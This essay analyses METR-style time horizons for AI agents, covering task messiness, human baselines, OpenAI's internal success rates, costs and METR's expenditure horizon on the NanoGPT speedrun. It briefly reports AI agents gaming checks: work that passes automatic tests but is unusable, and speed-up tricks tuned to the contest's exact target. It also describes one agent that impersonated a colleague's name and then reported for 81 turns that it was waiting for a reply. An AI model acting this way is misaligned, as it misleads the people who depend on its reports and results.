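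The researchers also chose features that they thought would be hard for the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the penalty. One small experiment had the opposite result from what they expected. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents, and they replaced the file names with meaningless ones and removed the report's name from the question. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, which made the task more than twice as long on METR's scale, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed.

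### Two hours for whom?

A task's length also depends on how well the person being timed knows the work. Kwa and colleagues report times for both a maintainer and a baseliner on four problems in their test on METR's own code.

| Problem | Maintainer | Baseliner | Ratio | Extra time | Best agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 0.88 |
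| Change how a calculation weights its data | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | 0 |
| One half of a two-part request | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.02 |

The maintainers graded each result as they would a colleague's, from 0 for work that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for work they could use unchanged. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, failed in about 30 attempts to add the comments, a five-minute job for a maintainer. The baseliners often had to look up the project's tools, whereas the agents knew the tools but could not keep track of the wider project.

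Dividing by these ratios turns a two-hour horizon based on newcomers' times into one of between six and 20 minutes based on maintainers' times. For longer tasks, this method probably shortens the horizon too much. The ratios differ by a factor of three, but newcomers always take between about one hour and an hour and a half longer than maintainers. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a constant slowdown. If so, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would still take a maintainer more than ten.

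A check on SWE-bench Verified gave a similar result. Baseliners took 8 to 84 minutes on four repairs that annotators had rated at under 15 minutes for someone who knew the code. On two repairs rated at one to four hours, they took two to three hours. All of this evidence comes from ten tasks, and some projects need knowledge that takes a new employee weeks to acquire. METR designed most of its test tasks to need little background, so the gap in completion time between baseliners and people who know the code should be smaller on those.

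### Short jobs that remain undone

In the 2025 essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails if AI could do tasks that take an hour. One reason it gave was the low success rate behind such horizons, and another was that horizons vary so much by field. The economist Tamay Besiroglu had worked out that an analysis like METR's, applied to chess, would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, even though they could do almost nothing else.

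The other reason was that real tasks are hard to separate from the work around them. The essay uses its author's emails as examples. An AI could write a polite reply to a message about a job, but it wouldn't know whether the author wanted the job or was free to talk on Tuesday. It also couldn't follow up on a conversation it hadn't heard. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording every conversation at work would raise privacy and security problems. An AI that could do every one-second task still couldn't run the economy by splitting all work into one-second pieces, because each piece depends on the others.

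METR's measurements don't cover emails like these, because its tasks come with all the necessary information. A freelancer given the same inbox wouldn't know the answers either, so the emails don't contradict METR's results. Epoch AI's point is that METR's tasks leave out a lot of ordinary work. Giving agents access to the information doesn't fully solve the problem. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents had the mailboxes and old records but still did worst when they had to work out something that nobody had stated.

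Work that people find easy can be hard for AI. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers and found that agents came closest to human quality in writing and data analysis. They were mediocre at administrative and repetitive computer work, which needs less expertise.

Some short tasks require speed. In *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026), a robot has to act before an opportunity passes. People operating the robot scored 85.4%, while an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored zero. The agent scored 46.1% when the test counted only a hundredth of its computing time, so much of its failure came from slow thinking. METR's horizon would not reveal this problem, because an agent on METR's tasks can usually take its time.

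### What a single horizon averages over

Suppose half of a test's tasks are programming, where an agent has a 12-hour horizon, and half are computer use, where it has a 15-minute horizon. With a slope of 0.6 for both, the agent's 50% horizon on the whole test is an hour and 44 minutes. At that length it completes 84% of the programming tasks and 16% of the computer-use tasks, so the overall horizon describes neither kind. If a project needs one task of each kind at that length, and success at one doesn't affect the other, the agent finishes the project 13% of the time. Adding more programming tasks to the test would lengthen the overall horizon without any change in the agent.

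METR's headline figure averages over easy and hard subjects and over tidy and messy tasks, and it measures a task's length by how long the task takes a newcomer. The average can be high even when AI is weak at a skill that delays progress on everything else. METR expects the automation of AI research, or of the economy, to depend on whichever skills AI acquires last, but its comparison had little data on fields with short horizons. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of its benchmarks tested.

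## Do test horizons predict success on real research work?

Test horizons only loosely predict success on real research work. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI could finish about half of the research tasks that take a person a little over two hours. They probably reached 80% success only on tasks of less than half an hour, far shorter than METR's trend would suggest for such capable models. But their success rate has risen quickly, and their 50% horizon may have grown almost as fast as METR's.

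### Work that passes the tests but can't be used

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Witkin quotes, that METR's automatic scoring limits the form a solution can take and reduces the need for judgement. A program can check that new code gives the right answers, but it usually can't check whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project. Lee adds that people in a workplace might not even agree on whether a finished task was done well.

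METR has twice compared automatic scores with human judgement. Its 2025 study of holistic scoring, in which reviewers assess a piece of work as a whole, found that work could pass the automatic tests and still be unusable. In March 2026, METR reported a similar result for SWE-bench, a collection of software repairs. The people who maintain the software would not have added many of the passing AI-written solutions to it.

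Even a modest rejection rate can shorten a horizon a lot. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, and reviewers reject the same share of its passing work at every task length.

| Share of passing work rejected | 50% horizon for usable work | 80% horizon for usable work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 h | 2 h 25 min |
| 10% | 9 h 16 min | 1 h 5 min |
| 25% | 5 h 23 min | None |
| 50% | None | None |

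When reviewers reject a quarter of the work that passes the tests, the agent can't produce usable work more than 75% of the time, however short the task, so it has no 80% horizon. Rejections affect the trend less. If reviewers keep rejecting a quarter of passing work as models improve, the 50% horizon for usable work stays a little under half of the measured 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate.

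Rejected work can still be useful. When a maintainer rejects a colleague's change, they usually explain what is wrong with it, and the colleague fixes it. An agent might also be able to fix its work after feedback, so its success rate on first submissions may understate what it could achieve.

A more direct test of usefulness is whether AI saves people time. In a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with early-2025 models than without AI. A 50% horizon of about an hour, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, evidently didn't guarantee any time savings for experts, who have to write instructions for the agent, wait for it and check its work.

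METR's follow-up, reported in early 2026, suggests that newer models speed developers up meaningfully. It probably understates the gain, because some developers refused to take part or left out certain tasks because they expected AI to make the work faster. Many also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. The change from a slowdown to a speed-up is consistent with the growth in horizons, but it doesn't show whether usefulness grew at the same rate.

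### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

AI companies can observe real work on a much larger scale. OpenAI's November 2026 report estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, because OpenAI did not time people on these tasks. For the first version of the data, published in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions with its coding agents, and grouped the tasks by estimated length. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November report covers a longer period and uses an updated method.

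Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the measured success rate considerably. If one task in five had an unclear outcome and the reported success rate was 35%, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 48%. The estimated task lengths add another source of error. A classifier might judge a task to be long because the agent struggled with it, which would make agents look worse on long tasks than they are.

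Human help also makes a large difference. In the September data, which covered January to July, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human direction and doesn't specify a success rate.

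Success varies as much by the kind of work as by its length. The November report gives these rates for work without human help, including two quoted by *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report:

| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
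| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Broader categories differ less. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Hardly any of this measures the choice of what to research. In September, high-level planning still made up very little of the text that agents produced at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra's initial training. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent.

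### How changing delegation affects the figures

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they change their choices as the agents improve. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that this may account for part of the rise in success.

This could bias the trend upwards if researchers learn which jobs suit an agent and stop delegating the others. Suppose an agent does only two kinds of task. It succeeds 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for running models. If monitoring grows from a fifth of its tasks to two fifths, its overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the model. That is about half the rise OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks.

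The September report suggests that something like this may have happened. Between January and August, the use of agents grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two jobs with the highest success rates in the table above.

But researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer work, according to the same report. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of that effect, because a three-hour task in October may be vaguer or more difficult than one in March. Researchers who trust an agent more will also give it problems they wouldn't have bothered to try before. In that case the agents improved more than the success rates show. OpenAI's published figures don't show which effect is larger.

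### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show growth.

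His 16-minute estimate is already higher than OpenAI's unadjusted data would imply, because he raised the success rates to allow for researchers giving agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't change his conclusions much.

He compares these horizons with what METR's data would predict for equally capable models. METR has no direct measurement, so he uses a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, about five more points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and roughly six hours, 41 times as long as Google's. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths more than 100-fold.

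If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay the forecasts by only about a year and a half at METR's latest doubling time. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted.

An agent with a short 80% horizon can still be useful. In a small survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI also says that attendance fell at several office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down, and that one team then stopped holding them. Much of the value evidently comes from work that a researcher supervises, or from attempts that are easy to discard when they fail.

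### Why real horizons are so much shorter

Part of the gap comes from using different human baselines. METR's human times are for skilled newcomers, while an estimate for a task inside OpenAI may assume a researcher who already knows the project. Naam estimates that this could make up to a tenfold difference, but notes that the gaps he finds are much larger.

In METR's test on its own code, newcomers needed 64 to 93 extra minutes. As a rough correction, adding that time to a 16-minute task gives 80 to 109 minutes, which reduces the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to between five and seven. For Google, the gap falls from a factor of 41 to between four and five. The correction assumes that both companies' estimates are for people who know the work, which isn't certain. A newcomer to OpenAI's systems might well need more than an extra hour and a half.

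The messiness of real work could account for much of what remains. On METR's messiness scale, work five points messier than the average test task would have a horizon about one-sixth as long. If OpenAI's tasks were that much messier, they would score about 8, a little below the score for a good research paper. That seems plausible for work inside an AI company, though METR had little data on tasks that messy.

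Unclear requests are one form of mess, and they shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests leave out something essential, so that the agent always fails at them. To succeed 80% of the time overall, it has to succeed at 94% of the rest. With a slope of 0.6, this cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth of its original length, but its 50% horizon only to two-thirds. If more than a fifth of requests were like this, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

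*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) studied such requests by removing information from clearly specified tasks and running agents on the altered versions to see which omissions affected the result. This produced 285 tasks from three existing benchmarks. When agents could question a simulated user, leading models differed widely in how well they recovered. Some asked too many questions, asked poor ones or misunderstood the answers.

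If OpenAI treats a researcher's reply to an agent's question as an intervention, the task won't count as completed without help, even when a sensible colleague would have asked the same question.

Naam has already adjusted for ambiguous requests, so they can't be counted again to explain his whole gap. The size of his adjustment still matters, because a difference of a few percentage points in the success rate near 80% can change the horizon by a large factor. The nine-hour prediction in the comparison is also uncertain, since an error of five points on the Epoch index would halve or double it.

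Even with these corrections, METR's horizons are not a good guide to how long a research task can be before an agent needs help. But the corrections show that the difference in level was largely predictable from METR's own results, and that much of it would exist even if METR had measured its test tasks perfectly.

### Is the gap widening?

OpenAI's success rates rose by a factor of roughly two or more in seven months, but we can't read the horizon's growth directly from that increase. We can estimate it by placing every task at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, at 2 hours 50 minutes or 5 hours 40 minutes, and fitting METR's logistic curve to the two rates for each month.

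| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slope each month | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slope each month | 13 min | 16 min | about 18 months |
| 50% horizon, one slope for both months | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, one slope for both months | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon grew fast however the curve is fitted. A doubling time of 3.5 months would be close to METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months, and one of 5 months would be slightly outside its confidence interval. The 80% horizon grew slowly only if the slope changed between March and October.

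Two success rates are a weak basis for estimating a slope. If October's rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the separate fit would put the 80% horizon at 24 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time at under eight months instead of 18. The agents would look better despite the worse result because the fitted curve would be steeper. METR's own models were easier to predict with a shared slope, which is some reason to prefer the last two rows.

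Naam has better data for this question, since OpenAI's charts are monthly and divide tasks into more than these two length bands. His finding of slow growth at 80% may be right, but it covers only four months. In August, OpenAI also began requiring researchers to run Astra in more secure environments, so some may have spent part of that period working with weaker agents.

Timing newcomers instead of insiders can't explain a widening gap between the two horizons. If newcomers take a constant number of times as long as insiders, both horizons grow at the same rate. If they need a fixed extra hour or so, the horizon measured in insiders' time should grow faster than METR's, and the gap should narrow.

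A change in how researchers delegate work could explain the slower growth. A constant share of impossible requests shortens every 80% horizon by the same factor and doesn't affect its growth rate, but a rising share slows its growth. The share would rise if researchers gave agents more high-level work and described it less precisely. The 80% horizon could then stay flat while the same models became much better at any given task. Another possible explanation is that AI companies train mostly on work that a program can check, and agents really are improving more slowly at everything else.

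The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. Starting from 16 minutes, an 80% horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach a working month of 167 hours in a little under three years. One that doubled every 18 months would take about 14 years. OpenAI could help show which explanation is right by keeping a sample of the requests its researchers made in March and running each new model on them, so that only the model changes.

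## What do agents cost, and how fast do they work, at their horizon?

An agent's time horizon does not show what its runs cost or how long they take. METR measures horizons in human working time and lets agents spend heavily to reach their best performance. Two agents could both have a 12-hour horizon even if one completes a 12-hour task in 20 minutes for $10 and the other needs two days and $1,000.

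With $1 million of computing, a company could run the first agent 100,000 times but the second only 1,000 times. Cost therefore affects how much AI research a given stock of chips can produce during a takeoff. Speed matters most when each step depends on the one before, because running extra copies of the agent then helps little. If a chain of experiments would take people a year, an agent that works five times as fast would finish it in about ten weeks.

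### How fast agents work

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR gives no exact figure because the time varies greatly with the agent's set-up and with the inference provider, the company whose chips run the model.

METR's comparison covers only successful runs, but an employer also has to wait for failed runs and for someone to check the results. Suppose an agent takes two hours on a task that takes a person ten, and checking each result takes another hour. At a 50% success rate, the first success takes six hours on average, so the agent's fivefold speed advantage shrinks to less than twofold. At a 20% success rate, it takes 15 hours, which is longer than the person would need. Running several attempts at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost per success.

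Agents also have to wait for the programs they run. If a task takes a person ten hours, including four spent waiting for a model to train, an agent that does everything else ten times as fast still needs 4.6 hours.

### What a success costs

A ten-hour task costs $1,500 if a person does it at $150 an hour. Suppose one agent run costs $300 and checking its result costs $150, so each attempt costs $450. If the agent can retry until it succeeds, and every attempt is equally likely to succeed, the average cost of a success is $450 divided by the success rate.

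| Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|
| 50% | $900 |
| 30% | $1,500 |
| 20% | $2,250 |

The agent saves money only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. Cheaper models would lower that threshold, but even free runs would lower it only to 10%, because at that rate checking alone costs $1,500 per success.

Retrying often works poorly because agents fail some tasks on every attempt. An employer who can't tell which tasks those are could let the agent try once and give any failures to a person. This costs $1,200 on average at a 50% success rate and $1,650 at 20%. Trying the agent first still saves money only above a 30% success rate, because the attempt must cost less than the success rate times the cost of doing the task by hand.

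### Does an hour of work get more expensive as horizons grow?

Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an expert would earn for the same task. Developers could have spent much more on each run and still undercut people. But the comparison doesn't show what agents cost on the longest tasks they can do, because it leaves out failed runs and many of the successes were on tasks well below the agents' horizons.

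*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, a December 2025 essay by Ord, considers how the cost of running agents changes as they take on longer tasks. Ord notes that over seven years models grew about 4,000-fold in size and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Developers also made them far more efficient, so the net effect on cost isn't obvious. If the tasks agents can do become three times as long each year and the cost of a run also triples, agents stay equally competitive with people. If the cost grows faster than that, agents will be able to do the longest tasks before it is affordable to use them that way.

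Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of running it on a task at its 50% horizon by the time a human takes to complete that task. He couldn't use METR's total spending for this, because METR runs agents until more computing no longer helps, and sometimes far longer. Instead, he used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows how each agent's horizon grows with the money spent on a run.

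Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so every constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1. For each agent, Ord found the line that just touches its curve. They touch at what he calls the sweet spot, where the agent's work is cheapest per human hour. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less and less to the horizon. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

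At their sweet spots, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3. The human software engineers in the chart cost $120 an hour. Near the agents' limits, the rates were much higher. Grok 4's rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the human rate, and half of its attempts would still fail.

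Agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He expects practical use to fall further behind METR's trend, since part of the trend would come from spending that can't continue.

Ord's numbers are good evidence that any one agent becomes much more expensive near its limit, but weaker evidence that hourly costs rise from one generation to the next. GPT-5 came out after o3 and had a longer horizon, yet its hourly cost at the limit was about a third of o3's. Grok 4 was more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost the same at its sweet spot. Ord lists the small selection of models as a limitation, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date. METR's prices for the OpenAI models were also provisional, and he suspects they were several times too high.

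Prices for a given level of ability can also fall quickly. According to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, matches the company's Claude Fable 5 on many tasks and costs half as much to run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 doubles Claude Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a coding benchmark, at a lower cost per task. These comparisons don't give a cost per human hour at the horizon, so they can't settle Ord's question, but they suggest that a high initial price delays the use of agents rather than preventing it. If agents can first do a task at four times the human cost, and their price then halves every six months, they match the human cost after a year.

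### METR's expenditure horizon

METR (2026) proposed a measure in July that includes cost from the start. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent gives more progress per dollar, and above it the person does. If A(x) is the improvement from spending x dollars on the agent, and H(x) the improvement from spending them on people, the expenditure horizon is the x at which

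A(x) = H(x)

The budget covers human labour or the model's tokens, plus the computing used for experiments. In a note published three days later, METR (2026) argues that money is a more natural unit than time for comparing people and agents on the same axes. METR's ordinary time horizon has no fixed budget and counts only passes and failures. The expenditure horizon also uses the size of each improvement, so it needs fewer runs to distinguish two agents.

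It assumes that agents start well and then run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR compares this to picking apples, where an agent quickly collects the fruit within reach but can't get any higher, so running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain. An agent will also look worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

#### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

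To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. They had spent 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from the code and the discussions around it, then scaled the estimates up because they were too low for those six records. The result was about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. The whole contest took roughly 1,650 hours of human work, worth about $250,000.

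METR then gave six models one long run each, starting from record 78, in which training took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips and a budget of up to $10,000 over five days for tokens and experiments. METR reran promising solutions more than 40 times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that only look faster.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speed-up distinguishable from noise, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and had the longest horizon, at $3,300. People would have charged about $3,750 for a 1.5% speed-up, so by the end of a $10,000 run even the best agent had cost well over twice as much as people would have.

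The agents were not much faster than people either. If Claude Opus 4.8 spent its money evenly over the five days, it reached its $3,300 horizon after about 40 hours. A person would need about 21 hours of work, or two and a half working days, to make the same progress. The agent took somewhat fewer days, but only because it worked through the night.

The contest's maintainer also estimated that only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's could go into the shared code. He rejected tricks that depended on the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached that target. His favourite change was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by timing the steps of its own training runs. He called most of the rest "mostly fiddling with knobs", and it was less likely to help with other models.

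#### How reliable is the $3,300?

The human cost is uncertain, so METR recalculated the two best results with other values for it. In the table, the speed-up in brackets is the horizon divided by the human cost of 1%.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.3%) | $2,300 (0.9%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.4%) | $9,400 (0.9%) |

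If people are more expensive than METR assumed, the horizon lengthens in proportion, but the speed-up barely changes because the agents had run out of ideas. If people are cheaper, the horizon shrinks sharply. At $1,000 per 1%, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon drops to less than a twentieth of its original length, slightly below GPT-5.5's.

METR probably underestimated the human cost. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours on general thinking and discussion, on top of his work on 18 individual records. Spread evenly, this adds 28 hours to each record, which more than doubles the six records' average of 24 hours. The true horizons are therefore more likely to be above $3,300 and $2,300 than below.

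METR also considers its agents' set-up wasteful, since experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. A cheaper set-up would hardly lengthen the horizon, because an agent that can find only a 1.5% speed-up has an expenditure horizon of at most $3,750, even if it works for free. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says this model needs 26% fewer steps for similar performance, but fewer steps mainly save money, so it would improve on these results mainly by having better ideas.

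For the same reason, the expenditure horizon is not the amount a buyer should spend on an agent. Suppose an agent's first $500 buys a 0.8% speed-up and further spending buys nothing. People would charge $2,000 for that speed-up, so the expenditure horizon is $2,000. But a sensible buyer would switch to people after spending $500, saving $1,500. METR describes this saving as a better guide to an agent's economic value, though it is harder to estimate.

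Training data can also distort the results. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements from the contest, which it had evidently learned about in training. METR found no sign that any model had learned about the records after number 78, but it can't rule out that developers had trained their models on the contest itself.

NanoGPT is also an unusually convenient problem because it has a single score, steady progress and tests that take less than two minutes. Testing a new training method for a frontier model may cost millions of dollars. METR tested agents working alone, but a researcher who used an agent for the cheap early gains and then took over could do better than either would alone. However, METR notes that AI assistance has sometimes slowed people down.

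### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

Most researchers at AI companies work alongside agents, and their use of agents is growing much faster than time horizons are. OpenAI reported the August figures below in September 2026. The later figures are from its November report, as cited by TechRadar.

| Daily use of agents at OpenAI, 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
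| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of human work costs $1,200. The median researcher's agents cost half that in mid-August and twice that in October. OpenAI calculates these figures from the prices it charges customers, so its own costs are probably lower, although it can't sell the computing its researchers use. Fortune (2026) attributes the more than tenfold gap between the median and the heaviest users to a small group that is comfortable running many agents, while most people use them hesitantly.

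These figures don't show whether a task has become more expensive, because researchers are also running far more agents. According to Infobae, by October each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. That is about 46 hours a day, or nearly two agents running around the clock. Dividing $2,400 by 46 hours gives about $52 per hour of running time. The average is probably higher, since $2,400 is a median and a few very heavy users would raise the mean.

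The spending also doesn't prove that the agents are worth their price. A task in the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range takes a person about five hours and 40 minutes, which costs $850 at $150 an hour. OpenAI's agents finished 35% of tasks in that range without help in October, so an unaided attempt pays for itself only if the run and the checking together cost less than about $300. The median researcher's daily spending would cover eight attempts at that price. OpenAI hasn't published the cost per attempt that corresponds to its success rates, so it's unclear whether its agents are below that limit.

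In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson found that the value of agent use at OpenAI has recently doubled about every month. Another year of monthly doubling would raise the median researcher's use from $2,400 to almost $10 million a day, which no company could afford. Spending growth will have to slow well before then, and after that agents can do much more work only if each dollar buys more of it.

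## What makes horizons grow?

Horizons grow when agents make fewer mistakes that they can't repair. Developers have achieved this with more computing power, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning on each task and more training on work similar to the test tasks. AI's help with AI research has probably also contributed since late 2025, at least at Anthropic, though researchers disagree about how much.

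### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task is a chain of n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ, and the number of steps it completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
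| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.95% | 1,386 | 446 |

When p is close to 1, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of the tasks an agent can do.

This is Ord's half-life model again, with steps in place of minutes. If it were exactly right, the growth from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would mean that fatal mistakes had become about 20,000 times rarer per minute of human work. A steady doubling time would mean that this error rate halves at regular intervals.

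*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested how well models carry out a long series of easy steps. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On every turn the model was given some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total could only come from faulty execution. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

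But the steps were not independent. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the record of earlier turns contained some. Letting the models reason before each answer largely fixed this, but making them larger did not.

### Recovering from mistakes

The independent-step picture is also too pessimistic because agents can notice and fix mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps are fatal, and it has a 50% chance of completing a task of 693 steps, rather than 69. Repairing 19 errors out of 20 would double that length, even if the agent still erred on 1% of steps.

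Kwa and colleagues found signs that models had become better at recovering from mistakes. They sorted 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 failed runs by o1 according to what went wrong. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's. More of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting its work too early. The comparison isn't quite fair, since o1 failed on harder tasks. Still, they attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

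AI agents could still get much better at recovering from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

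Going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample has no successful runs, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

### Training compute

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has grown about as steadily as horizons. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that both historically grew three- to fourfold a year. If horizons always grew in proportion to compute, slower growth in compute would have a large effect on horizons.

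| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6 months |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 2-fold | 12 months |
| 1.5-fold | 20.5 months |

Two quantities that both grow exponentially will stay in proportion whether or not one causes the other, so the historical match is weak evidence for this rule. In 2024 and 2025, horizons grew about tenfold a year while, according to the same post, companies' spending on compute grew no faster than before, which is evidence against a tight link.

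Compute must still matter a great deal, both for training the final model and for the experiments that lead up to it. The post predicts that growth in compute will slow after 2030 at the latest, because each further step would cost trillions of dollars. For now, AI companies have fast-growing revenue to spend on compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026.

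### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the usual explanation for the faster growth since 2024. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to successful attempts more likely. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as it can on nearly all of METR's tasks.

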